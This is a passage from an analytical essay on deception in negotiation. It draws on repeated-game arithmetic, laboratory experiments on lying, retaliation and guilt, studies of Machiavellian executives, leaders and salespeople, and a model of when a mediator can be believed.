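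Skilled bargaining, then, does not require deceit, but negotiators may not keep hard bargaining and lying separate in practice. *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception* (Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson, 2005) measured both legitimate competitive tactics and outright lies. People lied more when they saw a negotiation as a competition, and the distinction between tough and unethical tactics became less clear.

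## What deception costs when the parties meet again

A job candidate who invents a $2,500 loss to get more money for starting early will then work for the company they deceived. Most people who negotiate for a living also deal with the same counterparts more than once, so they have to weigh what a lie gains them today against how it may hurt them later.

### When one lie pays

Suppose a fish wholesaler expects to earn v on each future order from a restaurant. The wholesaler can earn an extra g on today's order by lying about when the fish was caught. The restaurant discovers the lie with probability p, and if it does, it never orders again. The wholesaler values the next order at d times the same order today, where d is between 0 and 1, perhaps because the wholesaler is impatient or because the restaurant could close before then.

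If the restaurant keeps ordering, the future orders are worth:

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

The lie puts all of this at risk with probability p, so lying once pays when:

g > p·d·v/(1 − d)

Suppose the lie gains $20 and each future order is worth $100. The table shows the smallest gain that would make a lie worth the risk.

| Weight on the next round (d) | Chance of discovery (p) | Gain needed | Does a $20 lie pay? |
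|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $90 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $10 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | $18 | Yes |

At d = 0.9, future orders are together worth as much as nine orders today, while at d = 0.5 they are worth only one. A long relationship therefore makes honesty more profitable than a lie worth $20 if one lie in ten is discovered, but not if only one in fifty is.

Lying on every order pays under exactly the same condition as lying once. Always lying is worth (g + v)/(1 − d(1 − p)), always being honest is worth v/(1 − d), and comparing the two gives the same inequality. At d = 0.9, honesty is worth $1,000 in total, while lying every time is worth about $632 if p is 0.1 and about $1,017 if p is 0.02.

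The chance of discovery depends heavily on what the lie is about. Someone who buys a computer with a faulty hard drive will probably find the fault, but a company may never learn that a job candidate who demanded $2,500 would have taken $1,000. Bluffing about one's limit is therefore safer than lying about facts, even between people who deal with each other for years.

The condition also assumes that the wholesaler can't replace the restaurant and that nobody else hears about the lie. If another customer worth $80 an order is waiting, losing the restaurant costs only $20 a round, and at d = 0.9 and p = 0.1 the gain needed to make the lie profitable falls from $90 to $18. If instead the restaurant warns four other customers who are worth as much, and they leave too, the gain needed at p = 0.02 rises from $18 to $90. So a liar who has many possible partners loses little by being caught, as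 long as those partners don't talk to each other.

### Retaliation

Real victims may do more than walk away. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) had 110 pairs of students play four rounds of the ultimatum game, with sums of $27, $47, $25 and $13. The same student in each pair proposed the split every round, and both could send messages. In some pairs, the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, so the proposer could pretend it was small. After the second round, the researchers told some of these responders what the sums had been.

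Eleven responders found out that their proposer had deceived them, and only 4 of them accepted the next offer, although these offers averaged half of the money. Another 14 responders were deceived but did not find out, and 11 of them accepted. Honest proposers did about as well as the undiscovered liars.

Exposure therefore lowered the chance of acceptance by about 43 percentage points. On an even split of the $25 in the third round, this would cost the proposer a little over $5 on average. For comparison, proposers in the $47 round offered about $3 less when responders didn't know the sum. This is only a rough guide to how much proposers gained by lying, because most of them did not lie.

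Retaliation also cost the victims money. A responder who refused an offer in the third round received $5, so refusing an even split meant giving up $7.50. Responders who had learned of the deception earned an average of $6.45 in that round, compared with $11.05 for deceived responders who never found out. A victim who cared only about money would have accepted an even split, and a liar who expected that would have underestimated the risk of refusal. The proposers seem to have underestimated it, since those whose lies were revealed did not reliably improve their offers, and few apologised.

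Only 11 liars were exposed, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the test of whether exposure hurt liars more than honest proposers fell just short of statistical significance. The students also could not change partners and could punish only by refusing an offer, whereas a real customer can usually go elsewhere and lose less.

### Whether trust recovers

If victims eventually forgive, a negotiator caught lying loses less than the whole relationship. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested whether victims do forgive, using a repeated trust game with 262 people. In each round, participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, for whom it tripled to $18.

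The partner was fictitious and scripted to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a false promise that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9 from then on, an apology, both or neither. In each round, participants learned the partner's decision even if they had kept their money.

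Trust recovered almost completely after a few rounds of good behaviour if the partner had only been selfish, but only partly if the partner had also lied. Among people who received no promise or apology before the third round, those who had been lied to were still about 36 percentage points less likely to pass their money in the sixth round. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but they observed only five rounds of good behaviour and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

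Lying also made later promises less effective. When a partner had been selfish but had not lied, the new promise raised the share of people who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points. After two lies, the same promise raised it by about 7 points. The apology made no reliable difference in either case, perhaps because it offered no explanation or compensation.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of whether the lies would have paid. Averaged over versions of the third-round message, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one that was selfish but silent. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the silent partner $6.48. In total, the liar would have gained about $7 and then lost about $10. If the loss continued at the same rate indefinitely, the two lies would pay only for a liar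 whose d was below about 0.76. So even when victims stay in the relationship and partly forgive, a patient liar loses money if discovery is certain.

Some of the lasting damage may have come from losing money, because the false promises persuaded more people to pass their $6 in the second round and more of them lost it. On the other hand, the design made forgiveness easier than usual, because participants who had stopped trusting their partner still saw the partner behave well. By contrast, a restaurant that has changed suppliers won't notice that its old wholesaler has become honest.

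### Reputation among other negotiators

A reputation can make strangers defensive before a negotiation starts. In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) randomly paired relatively inexperienced negotiators with more experienced ones for an email negotiation. They told half of the less experienced negotiators that their counterpart was an expert in claiming value. This reputation was made up, so the experienced negotiators with and without it should have been equally tough on average.

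Novices who heard about the reputation judged their counterpart's intentions more negatively. They tried harder to claim value and put less effort into finding trades that would help both sides, and the pairs reached deals with lower total gains. Experienced negotiators normally got more for themselves than novices did, but those with the reputation lost this advantage.

The reputation was for hard bargaining, not for lying, so honest but assertive negotiators can lose out in the same way. A liar can also lose money on deals with people they have never deceived, and how much depends on how far word spreads. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business-school publication that reviews this research, a bad reputation is hard to repair because people notice behaviour that fits it and discard what doesn't.

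### How lawyers rate each other

Lawyers are useful for studying reputation because many of them negotiate with the same colleagues repeatedly. In an early survey by Gerald Williams, lawyers in Phoenix and Denver classed 65 percent of their colleagues as cooperative problem-solvers and 24 percent as competitive and adversarial, with 11 percent fitting neither group. For *Shattering Negotiation Myths*, Schneider (2002) later asked lawyers to describe how other lawyers negotiated and rate how effective they were. Schneider concludes that the results should end the myth that adversarial bargaining is more effective and less risky than problem-solving.

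These surveys cover real disputes in which clients' money was at stake, and their results are roughly what one would expect if toughness and trickery start to backfire as people get to know each other. But they are much weaker evidence about deception than they may seem.

A lawyer can be adversarial without being dishonest. Craver (2010), a law professor who uses a similar division, describes adversarial negotiators as seeking one-sided results and moving "psychologically against" their opponents, neither of which requires lying. If colleagues rate adversarial lawyers poorly, this may be because those lawyers are rude or stubborn rather than dishonest.

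The lawyers doing the rating also lacked most of the information they needed to judge effectiveness. Lawyers rarely know the lowest offer the other side's client would have accepted, so they can't tell whether a pleasant opponent got an excellent settlement or gave away too much. They may prefer opponents who gave away too much. In Barry and Friedman's lease experiment, one party's intelligence mostly benefited the other party, who would presumably have rated that negotiator favorably. And since the same person rated both style and effectiveness, a general liking or dislike could have affected both ratings.

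Opponents who never discover a lawyer's lies may describe that lawyer as trustworthy, cooperative and highly effective. Peer ratings can therefore show that lawyers known for trickery also tend to be seen as ineffective, but they can't show how well successful deceivers do.

*What Family Lawyers are Really Doing When They Negotiate* (Schneider, 2006) found that family lawyers appear more adversarial than other lawyers, even though their cases often involve continuing relationships. This is also awkward for the theory that repeated dealing encourages restraint. One possible reason is that the lawyers negotiate, but the divorced parents have to go on dealing with each other and live with any damage to their relationship.

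### Lies that nobody discovers

*Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?* (Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray, 2022) tested whether undiscovered lies can harm the liar, giving even negotiators who are sure they won't get caught a reason to avoid the people they deceive. In all four studies, deceivers tended to get better deals, and nobody exposed them during the negotiation.

In the first study, 491 pairs of online workers negotiated by chat over the sale of a used computer. The seller knew that the graphics card was defective and would cost $1,000 to replace. Half of the buyers had not noticed the defect, so the seller could deceive them by lying or keeping quiet. The other buyers said beforehand that the computer had crashed and that the card might be faulty, so their sellers had nothing to hide. Of the 246 sellers who could deceive their buyer, 181 did.

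These sellers felt much guiltier than sellers who had nothing to hide, and were less satisfied with the negotiation. They felt no happier, although earlier experiments had found that people who cheat on individual tasks often enjoy getting away with it. Van Zant and colleagues think the results differ because a negotiator deceives a particular person, who is harmed by it.

The researchers also varied the largest bonus that sellers could earn, from $1.00 to $12.50, and deceivers felt guiltier when they stood to earn more. The 65 sellers who could have deceived the buyer but chose not to were the most satisfied. However, this may reflect the kind of person who makes that choice more than the effect of honesty.

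In the second study, 228 pairs from two universities' participant pools negotiated the sale of the same computer, with a chance to win a $500 gift card. They then met the same counterpart by video and negotiated the sale of a laptop, with no opportunity to deceive. Sellers who had deceived the buyer in the first negotiation were less satisfied with the second too, even though their guilt had faded by then and they did no worse financially. For a third exercise, they could choose between the same counterpart and a stranger.

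The third study used 106 pairs of MBA students, who negotiated face to face over a property. The buyer's agent was told not to reveal that the client wanted to build a hotel, but could decide what to say instead. The more deceptive agents were less satisfied, with a correlation of −.21. These students probably expected the instructor to reveal everything afterwards, so they may have been worrying about their classmates' reactions. But the result held in a subgroup of 41 students after the researchers accounted for fear of retaliation.

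One weakness of the first three studies is that people decided for themselves whether to deceive. In the last study, with 528 pairs of online workers, the researchers randomly assigned buyers' agents to reveal or conceal the hotel plan. Again, the agents told to conceal it felt guiltier and less satisfied, even though they could blame their client.

The table shows satisfaction, rated from 1 to 7, and choice of partner. The comparison groups are sellers with nothing to hide in the two computer sales and agents told to be honest in the property sale.

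| | Satisfaction: deceivers | Satisfaction: comparison group | Chose same partner: deceivers | Chose same partner: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer sale, online workers | 4.7 | 5.0 | not measured | not measured |
| Computer sale, university participants | 4.1 | 4.3 | 68% | 77% |
| Property sale, online workers | 5.2 | 5.4 | 64% | 72% |

The difference in the choice of partner fell just short of statistical significance in the second study but was significant in the larger last study. The differences are small, and most deceivers were still willing to deal with the same person again. But a small difference can matter if the relationship is valuable. If an undetected lie makes the wholesaler 8 percentage points more likely to drop a restaurant worth $100 an order, the expected loss at d = 0.9 is $72, far more than the $20 gain.

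That calculation probably exaggerates how much the liar loses. Participants in the last study gave up very little by changing partners, since they were only dividing a $0.10 bonus in the final exercise. The wholesaler would presumably put up with some guilt to keep a good customer. If so, a liar who isn't caught mostly feels some discomfort and loses a few relationships that weren't worth much more than the alternatives.

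"Undetected" is also slightly too strong, because in the first study, buyers who were deceived rated their sellers as less honest than did buyers who could have been deceived but weren't. The main results held when the researchers took this into account. In the last study, some agents may have concealed the hotel plan by refusing to discuss it. Those told to conceal it rated their own dishonesty at only 3.1 out of 7, compared with 1.4 for the others. The study therefore measures the effect of being told to keep a secret, which often led to lying but didn't require it.

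### People who feel little guilt

If guilt causes these problems, people who don't feel it should avoid them. Van Zant and colleagues looked for such people in their second study, using questionnaires on empathy, self-control and how much participants cared about being moral. None of these traits reliably changed how much guilt people felt after deceiving someone. People with low scores still felt guiltier, by about as much as people with high scores.

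This doesn't show that everyone feels guilty. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to rule out moderate differences. "Low" meant one standard deviation below the average. About one person in six scores that low, and few of them would be nearly as callous as someone high in psychopathy. The researchers suspect that the trait most likely to matter is guilt proneness, which is how guilty people expect to feel after doing something wrong, but they didn't measure it.

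A negotiator who felt no guilt would still face retaliation and a bad reputation. In the wholesaler's case, lying would still be a mistake when p is 0.1 and d is 0.9. But when p is 0.02, lying is profitable, and guilt may be the main thing that stops people. So a lack of guilt is most useful to a liar, and most dangerous to everyone else, when lies are hard to discover.

It is unclear whether callous people behave differently in repeated dealings. *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* reviews studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Widom (1976) had 32 male psychopaths play 60 rounds and concluded that they could cooperate and predict what another person would do. Mokros and colleagues (2008) found that criminal psychopaths in a high-security hospital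 made selfish choices more often than healthy adults.

The study's own experiment had 314 people play 15 rounds online. It measured three parts of psychopathy: meanness (callousness and lack of empathy), boldness (staying calm under threat) and disinhibition (poor impulse control). None of them predicted how often people cooperated overall. Disinhibited people were less likely to keep cooperating from one round to the next, but meanness made no reliable difference. This would fit the idea that people damage relationships more through impatience (a low d) than through coldness.

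However, the opponent was a computer program, and 165 of the 314 participants didn't believe at all that they were playing against a person, so they had no one to feel guilty about or offend. The program was also very forgiving. Until the last two rounds, it punished players only after they had defected twice in a row. With the usual prisoner's dilemma ordering of the game's payoffs, which ran from 1 to 4 points, someone who defected every other round would have averaged 3.5 points before the last two rounds, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The disinhibited players' lapses may therefore have earned them money, and testing whether impulsiveness loses players money would require a less forgiving opponent.

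## Machiavellianism among leaders, executives and salespeople

Laboratory negotiations last minutes, while politicians, executives and salespeople bargain for years, often with the same people and for much higher stakes. If manipulation makes people better negotiators, or eventually harms them, we should see the effect in their careers.

Career success is harder to interpret than a negotiated price, because getting a position, performing well in it and negotiating well are different achievements. A sales manager may get promoted by flattering the directors, run the department badly, and still get excellent terms from suppliers. Most studies of working people measure either whether they got the position or how well they perform in it, so they are only indirect evidence about negotiation.

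### Attaining power

The strongest evidence on attaining power comes from *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020), which used personality questionnaires that American students had filled in and contacted the same people about 14 years later. In the first study, 457 of them reported their influence at work, their control over subordinates and their rank. In the second, 214 others did the same, and 540 of their coworkers also rated them. Both studies examined disagreeableness, the opposite of agreeableness in the Big Five. It is broader than Machiavellianism because it includes being cold and quarrelsome as well as deceitful.

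Disagreeable students ended up with no more power than anyone else. On a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, the relationship between disagreeableness and later power was .045 in the first study (95 percent confidence interval −.04 to .14) and .02 in the second. For extraversion, it was about .25 in both. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than those at either extreme, and disagreeable people had no reliable advantage even in organisations with a combative culture.

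The second study suggests a reason. Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, which was associated with more power, but they were also less helpful and generous, which was associated with less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Power correlated most strongly (.49) with "political" behaviour, such as building alliances with influential people, and disagreeable people did no more of this than others. Anderson and colleagues define political behaviour as persuasion and influence, not exploitation. However, they measured behaviour and power at the same time, and powerful people may find it easier to make influential allies.

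Alexander Marbut and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of Machiavellian leadership covering 163 samples and 510,925 people. They found no consistent link between Machiavellianism and becoming a leader, according to Dolan (2025) in *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) found a weak tendency for more psychopathic people to become leaders. Narcissists are also more likely to become leaders, but the meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* attributes this to their extraversion and finds that they are no more effective once in charge.

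### Performing in the job

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 people. They measured job performance by objective figures, such as sales, or by ratings from supervisors, peers or subordinates, but excluded people's ratings of their own work. They also looked at counterproductive behaviour, such as theft and mistreatment of colleagues. The table shows the average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

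| | Job performance | Counterproductive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.07 | .25 |
| Narcissism | −.03 | .43 |
| Psychopathy | −.10 | .07 |

A correlation of −.07 is very small. If Machiavellianism and performance are both normally distributed, about 48 percent of people with above-average Machiavellianism perform above average, compared with 52 percent of everyone else. All three traits together explained about 1 percent of the variation in performance, so the questionnaires are nearly useless for predicting who works well. They are fairly good at predicting who behaves badly at work, since the traits explained more than a quarter of the variation in counterproductive behaviour.

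Few of these people negotiated for a living. Of the 146 samples that measured performance or counterproductive behaviour, 60 came from law enforcement, 11 from management and 11 from sales or marketing. Being manipulative may affect a police officer's career differently from a dealmaker's. But O'Boyle and colleagues found no sign that Machiavellians did better in jobs with more authority, where manipulation might be expected to help.

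The newest evidence on psychopathy supports the same conclusion. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, pooled 166 samples totaling 49,350 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, reports that people with more psychopathic traits did their tasks worse and gave their colleagues less voluntary help.

Performance ratings are less reliable when the person under review is manipulative, because they may have manipulated the supervisor who rates them. Marbut's results suggest that this matters, since bosses and coworkers considered Machiavellian leaders about as effective as other leaders, but their subordinates reported abuse, burnout and low job satisfaction. Marbut told Dolan that peers and supervisors tend not to notice how bad the worst cases are.

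Leaders' Machiavellianism explained nearly half of the variation in followers' ratings of their relationship with the leader, which implies a correlation of about .7 in size. That is very large for personality research, and some of it may reflect dislike, because an employee who resents a boss could easily rate the boss as more manipulative and the relationship as worse. Even so, Machiavellian leaders seem much better at satisfying their superiors than at keeping their subordinates' goodwill.

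Machiavellians' success may depend on a separate skill. *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness* reports that Machiavellian leaders do well only if they also have a lot of political skill, meaning the ability to understand people at work and influence them. O'Boyle and colleagues could not test this because the questionnaires in their samples measured only willingness to manipulate.

### Salespeople over time

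An annual performance rating could also hide early gains and later losses. *Understanding the Performance Effects of “Dark” Salesperson Traits* (Satornino, Allen and colleagues, 2023) looked for such changes by matching personality questionnaires with performance data from a national insurance agency. According to Big Think, the study used monthly earnings over 18 months.

Narcissistic and psychopathic salespeople did better than their colleagues at first but then lost the advantage. Machiavellian salespeople gained little at first and did better later. Averaging performance over the whole period could hide these changes, which is one possible reason why the correlations in the large meta-analysis are so small.

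In a second study, at a direct sales organisation, the researchers asked salespeople which colleagues mattered most to their success. They used the answers to calculate how easily news about each person would reach friends of friends. If Ana takes credit for Ben's sale, for example, the story may reach Ben's contacts or go no further than Ben. The researchers' summary, *How Dark Personality Traits Impact Sales Performance*, reports that when news about them could travel easily, narcissistic and psychopathic people sold less in later periods, while Machiavellians sold more.

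The narcissists and psychopaths fit the theory that lying benefits the liar less when more potential partners hear about it, but the Machiavellians don't, at least if they were behaving just as badly. They may have hidden their misconduct better, or they may have behaved well because people were watching. The second explanation is plausible because high scorers in Spitzer's experiment were especially selfish when they had no punishment to fear. A salesperson with a high Mach score may therefore behave well for selfish reasons and largely deserve a good reputation.

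These results also concern selling more than haggling. An insurance agent usually can't change the price of a policy, and earnings depend on how many people the agent calls as well as on persuasiveness. Eighteen months is also too short to show whether the Machiavellians' advantage lasts.

### Rating presidents from books

Psychologists can't give questionnaires to dead presidents, so they work from what others have written about them. Simonton (1986), in *Presidential personality*, started with a standard list of 300 adjectives and found that raters could reliably apply 110 of them to the 39 presidents up to that time. A statistical analysis grouped these adjectives into 14 dimensions, including Machiavellianism.

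*A Historiometric Examination of Machiavellianism and a New Taxonomy of Leadership*, a later study by Bedell, Hunter and colleagues, reviews Simonton's findings. Presidents who scored higher on Machiavellianism got more legislation passed, but they also had more legislative defeats, so they may just have tried to pass more bills. A president who gets 60 of 100 bills through Congress passes twice as many as one who gets 30 of 50 through, but has the same success rate. Deluga (2001), also cited in the review, found that more Machiavellian presidents received higher performance ratings and were more charismatic.

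Bedell and colleagues expected the same result for other kinds of leaders and got the opposite. They chose 120 well-known twentieth-century leaders from politics, business, religion and the military, and took six to ten statements by each from biographies, along with the surrounding sentences. After 25 hours of training, four doctoral students rated these statements on a reworded version of the Mach IV questionnaire. They judged how far a leader's words expressed a view, such as that flattery is wise, rather than whether the leader agreed with it.

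Richard Nixon scored highest on Machiavellianism, at 6.47 out of 7, followed by Martha Stewart and Benito Mussolini. Martin Luther King Jr. scored lowest, at 1.16. A separate panel used the opening and closing chapters of the biographies to score each leader's performance on 12 measures, such as the number of positive contributions and how long they lasted. More Machiavellian leaders did worse on 8 of the 12.

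This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because of how the researchers chose the leaders. Half sought power for themselves and half worked for the benefit of others. The power-seekers had higher Mach scores, and would probably make fewer positive contributions whether or not they manipulated anyone. When the researchers controlled for this difference and for leadership style, Machiavellianism predicted only 3 of the 12 measures.

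Knowing how a leader's career ended may also have influenced the ratings. The students could see the leaders' names, and most people who read Nixon's words will think of Watergate. In a small test, Bedell and colleagues found that hiding the names made no difference, but hiding them would not remove the bias of the biographers, who selected the quotations knowing how each leader's career had ended. The same biographies also supplied the information about performance, so a biographer's dislike of a leader could make both ratings less favorable.

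Such bias can work in either direction. Historians may call a president who trades favours for votes shrewd if the bill passes and clumsy if it fails, which would make Machiavellianism look useful for passing laws, as in Simonton's study. When a leader ends in disgrace, people may reinterpret earlier, ordinary manoeuvres as signs of bad character, which would make Machiavellianism look harmful, as in Bedell's. The two studies also defined success differently, so their disagreement is not very surprising. A study of 39 presidents has a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .44 or larger.

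Other traits seem to matter more clearly. Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues (2012) asked historical experts to describe the personalities of 42 presidents and compared these descriptions with independent surveys of presidential performance. Presidents with more "fearless dominance", the bold, socially confident side of psychopathy, received higher ratings, including for their relations with Congress. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* also links presidents' narcissism with persuading the public, handling crises and winning the popular vote. A president can be fearless and domineering without deceiving anyone, so these results fit the earlier evidence that assertive people do well in negotiations.

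### Influence in the Senate

Short video clips avoid some of the problems with biographies because raters see the politician directly. Leanne ten Brinke, who also led the family-business experiment, and her colleagues used them to study 151 US senators in *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2016).

Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* describes a study of 502 speeches from 1989 to 1998, one chosen at random for each senator in each two-year Congress. Trained coders watched the first minute of each speech and scored the senator's words and manner. Signs of virtue included positive facial expressions, talk of compromise and modest clothes. Signs of vice included a lack of emotion, an expansive posture and frequent use of "I". The researchers measured influence by how well senators persuaded colleagues to cosponsor their bills, which correlated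 highly with how many of those bills became law.

Virtuous senators became more influential after they took on leadership roles. Senators who showed signs of vice did not, and those who seemed psychopathic tended to lose influence. The comparison is useful because it separates holding a leadership role from using it well, and because senators need the same colleagues to cooperate with them for years.

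However, a skilled manipulator who wanted cosponsors would presumably smile, dress modestly and talk about compromise, and the coders would then count that person as virtuous. The study shows that senators who come across as cold and self-important win less support, but it can't show how well a charming and dishonest senator would do. Cosponsoring a bill is also a small favour compared with the concessions senators have to extract from each other in a serious negotiation.

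### Honesty as a diplomatic asset

States deal with each other for even longer than senators do, and a diplomat's most important statements are often threats. Anyone can make a threat, so an adversary has little reason to believe one unless bluffers risk losing something. Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that they risk their reputation. If a state is caught bluffing, others discount what it says in later disputes, when it may badly need them to listen. A state therefore does better to give way on minor issues than to bluff about them, so that others believe its threats on the issues it would fight over.

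One of Sartori's cases is China's warning in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War if American forces advanced into the north. The United States did not believe the warning, and Sartori attributes this partly to earlier threats over Taiwan that China had not carried out. China's reputation for bluffing harmed both countries, even though this warning was true.

The theory applies the condition for when a single lie is worthwhile in a repeated relationship, but replaces the value of future orders with the value of being believed. It predicts that states will usually be honest with each other, and John Mearsheimer reached a similar conclusion about their leaders in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011). Mearsheimer, who is known for a bleak view of international politics, expected to find a lot of lying between leaders. He found less in the historical record than he expected, and leaders seemed more willing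 to lie to their own citizens.

Mearsheimer's explanation differs from Sartori's, in which leaders are honest because others might believe them. He argues that rival leaders often don't bother to lie because they trust each other so little about security that a lie is unlikely to work. Both explanations could be right about different relationships. A government may protect its reputation among allies and trading partners but expect an enemy to check everything it says.

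The historical record probably understates how much leaders lie, because the most successful lies may never be discovered. Mearsheimer also distinguishes lying from concealment and from "spinning" (arranging true facts to give a favourable impression), and regards both as common. Concealment is close to lying by omission, and spinning is close to paltering. So diplomats seem honest mostly because they avoid outright lies, and they may still deceive in other ways.

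### What chief executives pay

*Bargaining your way to success* (2022), by Tessa Recendes and colleagues, recorded the terms of deals, which none of these other studies of leaders did. It covered 198 chief executives of large American companies in the S&P 500 between 2000 and 2011. Trained psychologists rated the executives' Machiavellianism from public videos, because executives rarely agree to fill in personality questionnaires and a manipulative one might not answer honestly.

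The most relevant results concern 186 acquisitions. A company buying another usually has to pay a premium, an amount above the target's current market value. Bahr, in a summary for the Strategic Management Society, reports that companies with highly Machiavellian chief executives paid premiums 12.11 percent lower, saving about $157 million, or 3.6 percent of the average deal. These figures imply an average deal of about $4.4 billion, including a premium of about $1.3 billion.

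Companies with Machiavellian chief executives also paid about $101 million less for the goods they sold and $36 million less in interest, together equal to 6.6 percent of the average company's net income. No chief executive negotiates every supply contract, but Recendes and colleagues suggest that Machiavellian ones spread a culture of hard bargaining through the company. Burnam and Petrenko (2022), in *Machiavellianism Isn't (Always) A Bad Thing*, give the example of Boeing under Dennis Muilenburg, who insisted on bigger price cuts from suppliers, a demand that other managers then repeated. Muilenburg took over in 2015, after the period that Recendes and colleagues studied.

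This is the best evidence that Machiavellians get better terms in real negotiations, where the counterparts are professionals with expensive advisers. It doesn't show that they use deceit to get them. The researchers describe Machiavellian chief executives as people who distrust the first price they hear, collect more information and care a lot about winning. An honest but suspicious buyer would do the same. Burnam and Petrenko also mention earlier research in which narcissistic and overconfident chief executives, by contrast, paid more for acquisitions.

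A low premium also doesn't necessarily mean a good deal. Someone who walks away from expensive targets will pay low premiums on the companies they do buy, but may miss acquisitions that were worth the money. They may also choose companies that nobody else is bidding for, and Lipton's estimate of the value of another bidder suggests that competition can matter more than negotiating skill. Low production costs can also be misleading, since a supplier forced to accept a lower price may deliver worse parts or look for other customers.

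Machiavellian chief executives also seem to bargain well for themselves. *Chief Executive Officer (CEO) Machiavellianism and Executive Pay* (Recendes, Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that they receive higher pay and larger severance packages. The difference in pay is more than $1.5 million a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *Personality Can Explain Why Some CEOs Earn Higher Salaries*. Their senior colleagues also earn more. The researchers think this is partly strategic, because it buys loyalty and narrows the pay gap, which helps the chief executive argue for another raise. That would be manipulation, but the data only show that the payments go together. The extra pay is small compared with $137 million in lower costs, so shareholders might reasonably think it worthwhile.

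### Which manipulators researchers see

The findings on chief executives seem to contradict those on ordinary employees, among whom Machiavellianism had almost no relationship with performance. This may be because studies of chief executives leave out the manipulators who never reached that position.

Suppose a group of companies has 1,000 managers, of whom 200 are highly Machiavellian. Only 20 of these 200 are good at manipulation, and 4 of the 20 become chief executives. The other 180 antagonise people and never become chief executives. Among the remaining 800 managers, 16 become chief executives. Machiavellians then make up 20 percent of both the managers and the chief executives, so the trait gives no advantage in reaching the top, much as Anderson and colleagues found for disagreeableness. But every Machiavellian chief executive is good at manipulation. A study of chief executives might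 correctly find that these four get excellent deals, but a manager who imitated them would most likely antagonise people and fail to reach the top, like the 180.

The other 16 chief executives also had to be good at something, so this explanation works only if companies select more strictly among manipulators than among other people. They may, because a manager who makes enemies probably needs better results to keep the job.

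Dark traits are nearly three times as common on corporate boards as in the general population, according to Bahr. This doesn't show that the traits help people get onto boards. Manipulative people may be keener on such jobs, or power may change how people behave. Anderson and colleagues favour the second explanation for why some powerful people behave unpleasantly.

O'Boyle and colleagues also note that the better someone is at manipulation, the less likely their coworkers are to notice it. The psychologists who watched videos of chief executives could recognise a cynical remark or an obvious determination to win, but an executive who was good at hiding such attitudes would have received a low score. The "highly Machiavellian" executives in the study may therefore be the ones who are open about driving a hard bargain. In that case, suppliers knew what to expect from them, and the savings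 are better evidence about toughness than about deceit.

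## When a mediator can be believed

China's warning in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War was true, but the United States did not believe it. A mediator could deliver such a warning instead. Some mediators can also offer aid or threaten sanctions, but one who only carries information has no influence unless the parties believe it. Several mathematical models suggest that a neutral mediator who wants only peace has a strong motive to lie, although people often assume that such a mediator is ideal for this role.

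### Warning one side that the other will fight

Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) models a mediator who tells one party how willing the other is to fight. The example below applies Kydd's illustrative values to 100 square miles of disputed land.

Country A holds 60 square miles and country B holds 40. If they fought over all 100, A would have a 40 percent chance of winning and B 60 percent. War would cost A the equivalent of 30 square miles. It would cost B anything from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely, and only B knows the figure. B can expect 60 square miles from a war, minus its costs, so it would rather fight than keep its present 40 if its costs are below 20. A therefore thinks B is equally likely to be resolved (willing to fight) or reluctant.

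The model has three steps:

1. The mediator gets information about whether B is resolved or reluctant, which is right 60 percent of the time.
2. The mediator tells A that B is probably resolved or probably reluctant, truthfully or not.
3. A offers B some land, and B either accepts or goes to war.

The mediator can't just ask B whether it is resolved, because B would say yes either way. Kydd assumes the mediator has another source, such as an intelligence service.

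Without a mediator, A does best by offering 15 square miles, which leaves a 12.5 percent risk of war. If A believes the mediator, its offer depends on the message. The table shows the offers and the resulting risk of war, given what the mediator really knows.

| Message to A | A's offer (square miles) | Risk of war if the mediator's information is "reluctant" | Risk of war if the mediator's information is "resolved" |
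|---|---|---|---|
| "B is probably reluctant" | 10 | 20% | 30% |
| "B is probably resolved" | 18.3 | 3% | 5% |

Saying that B is resolved makes war less likely, whatever the mediator knows. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say so. But A can work this out, so it ignores the message even when it is true and offers 15, as it would without a mediator.

Now suppose the mediator is biased towards A and values A's land and the avoidance of war exactly as much as A does. If the mediator's information is that B is reluctant, telling the truth is worth 42.0 to the mediator and exaggerating is worth 40.6, because exaggerating makes A give away land unnecessarily. If the information is that B is resolved, telling the truth is worth 40.1 and lying is worth 38.0, because the lie makes war too likely. The mediator is honest in both cases, so A can believe the warning.

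With these numbers, the mediator has to care about A's land at least 78 percent as much as A does to be believed. Above 138 percent, the mediator would hide B's resolve so that A would not make concessions that A itself would want to make.

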